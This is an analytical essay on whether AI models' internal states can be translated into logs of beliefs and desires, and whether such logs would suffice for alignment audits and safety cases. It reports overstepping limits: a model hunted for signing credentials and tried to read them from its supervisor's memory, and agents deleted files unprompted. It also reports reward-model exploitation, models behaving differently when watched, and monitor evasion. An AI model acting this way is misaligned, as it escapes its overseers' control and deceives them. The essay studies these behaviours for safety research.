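A thought log, like the one Chalmers sketches for a chess program, would record the attitude along with the content. He borrows a general format from David Lewis, where each entry gives the attitude, its strength (credence for a belief, utility for a desire), the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Where possible, Chalmers would add the system's reasons by linking earlier entries to the later ones they helped to produce.

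The attitudes in the chess log are all occurrent, meaning active at the time. A log of such attitudes would grow with every token, while a record of the dispositional attitudes in the weights would change only with training.

Some attitudes are neither stored in the weights nor currently in use, but are held in activations saved from earlier in the conversation, where attention can retrieve them later. For example, a user might mention that a meeting is on Thursday and later ask about lunch. While the model answers the question about lunch, the date remains in the saved activations.

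### How far existing tools get

Probes can already detect something like a belief. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves alone, then trained probes that could identify from its activations which squares held black or white discs. When they changed an activation to represent a white disc instead of a black one, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Chalmers considers this fairly strong evidence that the network has an attitude to propositions such as "there is a black disc on e4".

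But each probe tests for one proposition chosen in advance, so a set of probes could not detect a belief that nobody had anticipated. Training a probe also requires examples for which researchers know the right answer. In Othello they can look at the board, but they have nothing comparable to check for a system's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals.

Feng and colleagues partly solved the first problem in 2024 by looking for the parts of a proposition separately. When a language model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, it tags its states for Bob and Peru by adding the same vector to both, and tags its states for Alice and Laos with a different vector. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches the tags. Together, the probes can recover the proposition that Bob lives in Peru.

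The philosopher Anna Tsvetkov objects in a draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, that this shows only tagged concepts. She thinks a network encodes a proposition only if it combines the concepts into a single structure, and shared tags don't do that, just as giving two files the same label doesn't merge them. This requirement seems too demanding. The words of a sentence also stay separate on the page, and a network that uses its tags to answer questions about who lives where has the information in a usable form. Her stronger objection is that nothing in the tags represents the relation of *living in* a place. The same tags might fit "Bob fled Peru", in which case the researchers supplied "lives in".

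Other researchers have looked for a general sign of belief, a direction in activation space that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the results. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later studies did better, but one needed two directions, only one of which worked the same way for affirmative and negated statements. Friedman and Duede also doubt that such a probe must be detecting truth. If experts believe nearly every true sentence in its training data, the probe may have learned to detect expert opinion.

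The nearest equivalent for goals is a direction that switches a model between complying with a request and refusing it. Some take this direction to encode a desire not to answer. Studies from 2025 found several independent directions for refusal, which may correspond to different reasons, such as following a policy or acting as a responsible assistant. Tsvetkov concludes that it is very hard to assign a particular attitude to a particular state, because one state can contribute to many attitudes and one attitude can involve many states. This difficulty doesn't rule out reading attitudes from states, since letters also appear in many words, and people who know the spelling can read them. A more basic doubt is whether the direction encodes a desire at all. Chalmers warns that a feature labelled "sycophancy" may make a model flatter people without the model having any concept of flattery, let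 alone the goal of flattering. Similarly, a refusal direction could make a model refuse without representing refusal as a goal.

An advantage of sparse autoencoders is that nobody has to choose the entries beforehand. Chalmers suggests applying one at every token to log the active concepts. He thinks a few entries may already stand for whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or for an attitude such as uncertainty, but he rules out a separate entry for every proposition. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after his paper, come closer to what he wanted because they produce sentences, which sometimes attribute suspicions or plans to the model. But the sentences also contain made-up details, and the even-number experiment did not show whether a description had captured a belief or only a record of the instructions.

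A model's chain of thought is already in sentences, which often include explicit goals and probabilities. Chalmers's main objections are that the reasons written there for an answer can differ from the real ones, and that the text probably leaves out important attitudes. The later J-space experiments support both Chalmers and the defenders of written reasoning. Claude evidently used the steps it wrote out in maths, but it did not always mention its suspicion that the blackmail scenario was a test.

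### One umbrella, two explanations

All these methods assume that attitudes can be found inside the system. Interpretationists instead think that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever attitudes make the best sense of it as a whole. Donald Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour. Daniel Dennett recommends the "intentional stance", in which we treat a chess computer, for example, as wanting to win if that helps us predict its moves. Lewis's interpreter can use every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers adapts Lewis's version to AI, where the facts include the network's inputs, outputs and history as well as its weights and activations.

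Beliefs and desires are hard to separate because each explains an action only together with the other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of both. Roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it, along with your other beliefs, were true.

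A woman who takes an umbrella when she leaves the house may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want shade. We could find out which by watching when she opens it. But some rival explanations would fit everything we could ever observe her do, as we can show by assigning numbers to her beliefs and desires.

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
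| Probability she gives to rain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value to her of staying dry in rain | 10 | 2.5 |
| Expected benefit of the umbrella | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |
| Value to her of one euro if it rains | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value to her of one euro if it doesn't | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value of a one-euro bet on rain | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 | 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.6 |

On both interpretations, she takes the umbrella if carrying it costs her less than 2, and she turns down the bet. The method is general. If *p* is the probability she gives to a situation and *u* is the value she places on an outcome in that situation, her choice depends only on the product *p* × *u*. An interpreter can multiply *p* by four, divide every *u* in that situation by four, and predict exactly the same choices. (The interpreter must also lower the probability of no rain from 0.8 to 0.2, and raise the values for dry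 weather to match.)

The second interpretation is surely absurd, since a euro is worth about as much to her in the rain as in the sun. But we know that from our knowledge of what people want, not from her choices. She could also tell us that she thinks rain is unlikely, but telling us is another action, and we need some view of what she wants before we can believe her.

Marcus Ashby (2026) raised this problem for thought logging in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster for that year's meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He argues that incompatible sets of attitudes may fit an AI system equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the system is ideally rational. The problem goes back to Quine's argument about translation. If Ashby is right, there may be no single sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log will depend on choices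 the interpreter has already made. He concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints on rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

In the umbrella case, one such constraint could be that money is worth the same in all weathers, which would exclude the second interpretation. For an AI system, we would need similar constraints on what goals it could reasonably have, and we can't simply borrow them from human psychology. Ashby's abstract does not propose any.

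Chalmers, writing before Ashby, already leans towards the first option. He accepts that theories based only on how a system uses its internal states often leave it indeterminate what those states represent, and notes that philosophers increasingly also consider what information the states carry. That would help if the umbrella-carrier were a machine that made its decision by multiplying two internal numbers, one that rose with dark clouds and another that rose with the discomfort of getting wet. Researchers could find both numbers, change each separately and check whether the first matched how often it rained. But training might instead have taught the machine to go straight from dark clouds to an expected benefit of 2. A log that listed a belief about rain and a desire to stay dry would then describe two states where the machine had only one.

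The loan system's behavior can also be explained in two ways. If it keeps refusing members of one group, it may want to avoid losses and believe that they won't repay, or it may have refusing them as a goal. Its developers could tell it that an insurer will cover every unpaid loan. If it then accepts applicants from the group, it probably did not have refusing them as a goal. If it still refuses them, it may have that goal, or it may not believe the developers. A probe could help by showing whether the system had registered the guarantee.

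### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers rely too much on looking inside AI models. One of their arguments rests on the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides her actions and fits with the other things she says, so it would pass many of the tests researchers use for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake.

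A language model continuing a user's story might likewise treat the story's premise as true. A probe that detects what the model treats as true could respond the same way to the premise and to an ordinary fact. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to end the story, raise the stakes or supply contrary evidence, and see what the model did. Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training, instructions, prompts, available tools and how much of the conversation it can see.

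Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions in reply to Williams. He looked at a model that had settled on "hat" as the last word of a rhyming couplet while "cat" still influenced the line it wrote. He took this as a sign that the model was not committed to "hat" in the way a person commits to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose ways of carrying out a plan that leave the fallback open. It is hard to tell from one couplet whether the model was undecided or was keeping "cat" as a fallback.

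This argument doesn't require Chalmers to give up his project, because the facts his interpreter may use include inputs and outputs. It is a good objection to attributing a belief to a model based on a probe alone. Relying on behaviour alone would also be a mistake, as Friedman and Duede partly recognise when they mention that a model may change its behaviour if it detects that someone is watching. Testing such a model in many settings would reveal little if it recognised all of them as tests.

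### Are propositions the right units?

Even with a perfect set of tests, propositions might be the wrong form for describing how a network works. Networks can represent propositions, but it doesn't follow that they use them to compute. Later research on Othello networks found signs that they use many narrow rules. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played on a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then the discs on b4, c4 and d4 now belong to the other player. An observer can state this rule in words, but the network need not represent the rule, or the board as a whole, as a proposition.

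A network that gave directions in Manhattan is a clearer warning. It produced correct routes, but when researchers reconstructed the street map that its directions implied, they found intersections that don't exist and streets with impossible orientations. Someone reading a log that described the network as knowing the layout of Manhattan could have predicted the network's directions on ordinary trips, but might have been misled about what it would do if a street were closed.

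Chalmers replies that a system can have beliefs and goals without being built out of them. We explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, and would keep doing so even if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that looked like a sentence. He grants that an account of a network's algorithms will often predict its behaviour better, but argues that it may be too complicated for people to follow and won't give the system's reasons. He would also extend the concept of a propositional attitude to cover contents that are more like maps than sentences.

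This is a good defence of talking about an AI's beliefs, but a weaker one of keeping a complete log of them. If beliefs are a useful summary of many narrow rules, the log will be least accurate where the rules depart from the summary. Tsvetkov adds that revising the notion of a propositional attitude too far would lose the approach's main attraction, which is that people already understand one another in these terms.

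### An endless list of beliefs

A full thought log would be infinitely long if believing *p* also meant believing "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only active or significant attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion.

Tsvetkov finds a problem with each proposal. A log of active attitudes would omit a stereotype in the weights that skewed a model's answers without becoming an active thought. If we measured an attitude's significance by removing it and seeing what changed, we could overlook attitudes that have little effect individually but a large effect together. A search that relied on questioning the model might produce made-up answers. She also considers replacing the endless list with one general entry, such as "believes *p* or *q*, for every *q*", but objects that this wouldn't explain why a chess program chose one move over another. That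 objection seems unfair, since other entries in the log could explain the move.

The endless list depends on the principle that a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but no real system can. Chalmers notes that language models often give different verdicts on the same question when the prompt changes. If a model believed *p* in one setting and *not p* in another, and also believed everything that followed from the two together, it would believe every proposition, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Tsvetkov herself suggests that networks, like people, probably use shortcuts that ignore many consequences of their beliefs, although nobody knows how many.

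It also matters whether a system has stored a belief or can merely work it out. One network might store *p* and derive "*p* or *q*" when asked, while another might store the two separately. A log that listed the same beliefs for both networks would leave out this difference, which affects how they respond to new information. If they learned that *p* was false, the first would have no reason to keep affirming "*p* or *q*", but the second might still do so.

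We could limit derived beliefs to those the system can reach with limited effort. A model that can multiply could work out that 7,907 × 7,919 is 62,615,533, but it would be odd to say it believed this all along. Any limit on effort would be partly arbitrary, and the list of beliefs would still be far too long to write down. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them were sensible statements the model would affirm at once, nobody could record them all.

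Listing everything a system implicitly believes is therefore not a sensible aim. Listing everything it has stored and explaining how it draws conclusions is at least coherent, but the explanation would describe mechanisms, not attitudes. Readers would also have to work out for themselves what follows from the stored beliefs. Suppose a model has stored the facts that only the Frankfurt server records its actions and that this server is switched off on Sundays, but has not yet put the two together. An accurate log of its stored and active beliefs would not include the conclusion that its actions go unrecorded on Sundays. A developer who wanted to know this before the model did would have to infer it themselves.

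## Would a complete representation be enough for alignment?

Developers have already used translations that are far from complete in any sense to find faults in models. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) led researchers to faulty training examples. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian. The most obvious cue was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

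Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case, references to the language the model switched to appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed close to zero.

The descriptions did not have to be true to help find the faulty examples, because they only suggested where to look, and anyone could then read the examples. A hidden goal may have no such examples to check, so the auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 is a better guide to what translation can do for alignment. That model secretly exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its behaviour was based on a fictional study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such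 as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The model had learned to act on 47 of them.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to show that the model had learned that these preferences were documented flaws in reward models, so listing odd habits was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time and agents without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the flaws as such.

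The improvement is large, but even the better agents failed at least 85 per cent of the time. If runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 72 to 80 per cent chance of including at least one success, but developers who did not already know the answer would still have to pick out the correct report. Agents that could search the first-stage training documents gained no advantage from the NLA, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

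### The case for a readable world model

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that being able to read and edit an advanced system's world model (its store of knowledge about how things are and how they work) would be enough for robust alignment, even if the system's plans and values remained opaque. If so, a translation that was complete with respect to attitudes would be more than enough, since it would include the system's goals as well as its beliefs.

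The argument starts from a difficulty in specifying goals. People care about things such as one another's wellbeing, but training can reward only what somebody can measure, such as a rating. A system that understands people well should have an internal representation of wellbeing itself. Developers who could find it could use it as the target, and the essay describes three ways to do so:

1. They could train the existing system further until it pursued the target instead of the measurable substitute.
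2. They could keep the world model, discard everything else and train a new decision-making component on the target from the beginning, so that no earlier goals could interfere.
3. They could keep the world model and write by hand a procedure that searches it for actions that achieve the target.

The most ambitious target is human values. If these prove too confused to represent, the author suggests targeting the process by which people try to work out their values, or corrigibility, or what a person means by an instruction. If none of these works, researchers could study the extracted world model for ideas that might help them solve the rest of the alignment problem.

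The proposal depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, since people have to recognise the concepts they find. It also assumes that the system keeps its knowledge in one place and in a consistent format. The author gives the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If these are separate tasks, it can use separate models. But if its opponent talks during the game, the conversation may reveal how she will play, so the AI benefits from combining what it knows. Many components would then need to use this shared knowledge, which would favour a stable format. Researchers who worked out the format could read the whole world model at once instead of one feature at a time.

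When the author wrote, there was little evidence for this assumption in language models. Researchers had edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it did not mention the tower when it talked about Rome. The author suspected that a unified world model might appear only in more capable systems, or that existing models had one that researchers had not yet found. The later J-space experiments are more encouraging because a single swap of countries changed several of Claude's answers, although such swaps never worked for numbers.

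Timing is another difficulty. A system that knew a lot about its own mind would be especially useful to read, because its world model would include a description of how the rest of the system works. The author warns that such a system might also be capable enough to make reading it dangerous, and that developers could easily misjudge when it had become that capable.

### Choosing what the system should want

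Reading a system's goal does not change it. A developer who finds that the goal is to win its raters' approval still has to train or edit the system to have a different one. With a reliable translation, the developer could check after each round of training whether the goal had changed, but would first have to decide what the new goal should be.

One reader of the essay objected that a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match what people mean by their values, and may lack others because of how the system learned. The method for finding good goals would therefore have to influence how the system learned its world model. The author accepted that human values might be this muddled but expected corrigibility and the meaning of an instruction to be more definite. Another reader was optimistic about finding concepts of objects such as chairs but very pessimistic about finding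 human values, because researchers seemed to have plenty of ideas for learning object concepts and no adequate method for learning values.

Even if every concept is present and correctly labelled, the representation doesn't settle what the system should do. Suppose a woman says she wants to stop smoking, buys cigarettes every day, and would be grateful a year from now to anyone who had made her stop. A system that predicts her well may represent what she says she wants, what she will buy and what she will later be glad of. An interpreter could translate all three perfectly and still not know which the system should act on. Choosing among them is a moral question, and it becomes a political one when the system acts for many people who disagree. Using the process of moral reflection as the target postpones the choice, because someone still has to decide whose reflection counts and when it has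 gone far enough.

A target can also fail when a system searches hard for ways to achieve it. Suppose a system's concept of "a plan the user would approve of" wrongly includes one plan in every 100,000. Developers who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no mistake. But a system that considered ten million plans would come across about 100 that were wrongly included. It might well choose one of them, because a plan that ignores something the user cares about can often achieve more of everything else. This could happen even if the concept had been translated without error, because the concept itself would differ from ours in cases that nobody had checked.

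### What happens when developers remove a state

Knowing what a worrying state means does not reliably tell developers what will happen if they suppress it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model replied that it did not have the credentials to sign it. The user wrote, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

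An SAE feature that researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during the session and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model searched for credentials less because it did not propose reading the memory and continued by ordinary means. When they strongly amplified it, the model also searched less, but because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, and stronger amplification then made it rarer.

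Anthropic thinks the feature combines the idea of a risky action with disapproval of it. A simple formula shows how this could produce both patterns. If the feature has strength *x*, suppose that the idea attracts the model with a force of 2*x* and that disapproval holds it back with a force of *x*²:

tendency to misbehave = 2*x* − *x*²

When the feature's strength is 1, the tendency to misbehave is 1. Lowering the strength to 0.5 or raising it to 1.5 reduces the tendency to 0.75. But if the strength starts at 0.5, raising it to 1 makes misbehaviour more likely, and only raising it past 1 starts to make misbehaviour less likely. The label "unsafe and risky code" would be accurate throughout, but a developer could not tell from it whether to raise or lower the strength.

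The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all for intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity was slight, with a cosine of about 0.13 for the closest direction. The directions for such emotions also probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are not independent evidence.

Emotion directions also had surprising effects. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each session off just before that point. They then had the model continue while they added various directions to its activations. Adding the "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer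 who noticed signs of paranoia in a coding agent and added a calming direction might therefore have made destructive actions more likely.

In a different experiment on an earlier version of the model, suppressing directions related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently under observation moderately increased misbehaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Knowing that a direction means "this is a test" doesn't help predict which of these behaviours suppressing it will affect more.

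A model may also recognise a rule without following it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability evidence indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. A translation that captured all of a model's attitudes would include this awareness. To predict whether this awareness would restrain the model, developers would also need to know its causal role, including how its effects vary with its strength and with the model's other states.

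### What happens in new situations

An accurate record of a model's present states can also be insufficient to predict what the model will do next. When Mythos Preview reported that it lacked credentials, a log of its active attitudes might have shown a model that stops when it reaches a limit. After one more message from the user, it searched through memory. The disposition to search was presumably already in the weights, but it may not have been an active thought.

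A complete account of the weights' causal role would in principle cover every such case, but someone would still have to work out what it implied for the case that mattered. If situations differed in just thirty yes-or-no respects, there would be about a billion combinations, and a developer might never think to ask about a user who falsely insists that the model has done something before. The quickest way to get an answer for any one combination might be to run the model, which behavioural testing already does. Translation would be more useful if it revealed a general rule, such as "keep trying if the user seems disappointed", that developers could apply to situations they had not tested.

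Further training could make an accurate representation predict behaviour wrongly, even if its feature labels were still correct. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Its researchers could not explain the changes in behaviour just by looking at which features had become more or less active. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the behaviour.

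### Who would read the translation?

An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens to describe each activation. A conversation of 10,000 tokens could therefore produce up to 5 million tokens of description for a single layer, or 300 million for a model with an assumed 60 layers. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read the descriptions for one layer. Reading all 60 layers would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Even then, the descriptions would not contain all the information in the activations, because the activations cannot be perfectly reconstructed from them.

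Other models will therefore have to do most of the reading. Anthropic already works this way with a tool that takes less compute. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually strong. A system based on Claude sorted these into groups, removed those in which the model was, for example, only reading about deception or writing fiction, and filtered the rest for worrying behaviour. People then examined the most concerning groups.

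In one flagged case, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The result was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage other misbehaviour, a concern that checking the result alone would not have raised.

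The process depends on how reliably models choose what people see. In a model with 60 layers, a conversation of 10,000 tokens has 600,000 activations. If a reading model wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of their descriptions, it would raise about 60 false alarms per conversation. Developers could make it flag fewer descriptions, but it would then miss more real warning signs. It might also have the same blind spots as the model it was reading, or have goals that lead it to protect that model.

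Translating the reading model's activations too would not be enough for developers to establish trust in it. If it had 60 layers and read all 300 million tokens, its activations would produce up to 9 trillion tokens of description, which would need another reader. At some point developers have to rely on a different kind of evidence. They could insert descriptions of known plots into harmless material and count how many the reader reported, although this tests only for plots they can think of. They could also use an older, less capable reader, which might be less likely to deceive them but more likely to miss something subtle. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking readings could encourage it to satisfy the reader, whoever that is, and so make the readings less informative.

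### Using a reading in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a model has no goal of evading its monitors, and cites a translation of the model's internal states that shows no sign of one. The evidence the developer would need depends on what, if anything, gives those states a definite meaning.

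If a state's content depends only on its role inside the network, all the evidence for a translation is in the model. The developer can test the translation with interventions, and anyone else with the weights can repeat the tests. If content also depends on training history or on causes in the outside world, the safety case has to include facts about where the data came from and what training rewarded. An auditor with only the weights could not confirm the safety case, and the developer would have to review it whenever the model's training changed.

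For an interpretationist, a model could have the goal of evading its monitors even if the developer found no state labelled "evade the monitors", because several other states might produce behaviour that this goal best explains. Before concluding that the goal was absent, the developer would have to state what they had assumed about the model's beliefs and rationality, and check whether different assumptions would fit the evidence equally well but lead to an interpretation that includes the goal.

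If there is sometimes no fact about what a state means, the developer should rely only on claims that every acceptable interpretation supports. The developer can often restate these claims as predictions, for example that the model will leave its monitors running even when it could easily disable them and has no reason to suspect a test. If one interpretation predicts evasion in a situation nobody has tried, the developer needs to test that situation.

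Someone who thinks that the model's states have no content can still use a translation as an instrument. A barometer has no beliefs about the weather, but a fall in pressure is a useful warning because people have often seen storms follow one. Similarly, a phrase such as "avoid detection" in an NLA description would count as evidence of evasion only to the extent that such phrases had predicted evasion before.

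Šekrst and Geld propose standards that a developer could adopt on any of these views. They want stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm, so they would require their intervention tests in an audit but not in exploratory work. They would also report how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, and treat that rate as the minimum chance of error for claims nobody can check. Assuming this minimum is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that claims about a model's processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the text it has read.

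They also fear that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of a worrying description as exoneration. The auditing test gives an idea of how little that absence may be worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses an auditor that finds such motives 15 per cent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. After one report that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is

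(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 per cent. Ten such reports would bring it down to about 2 per cent if the auditor's failures were independent, but it would stay higher if the auditor kept missing the motive for the same reason.
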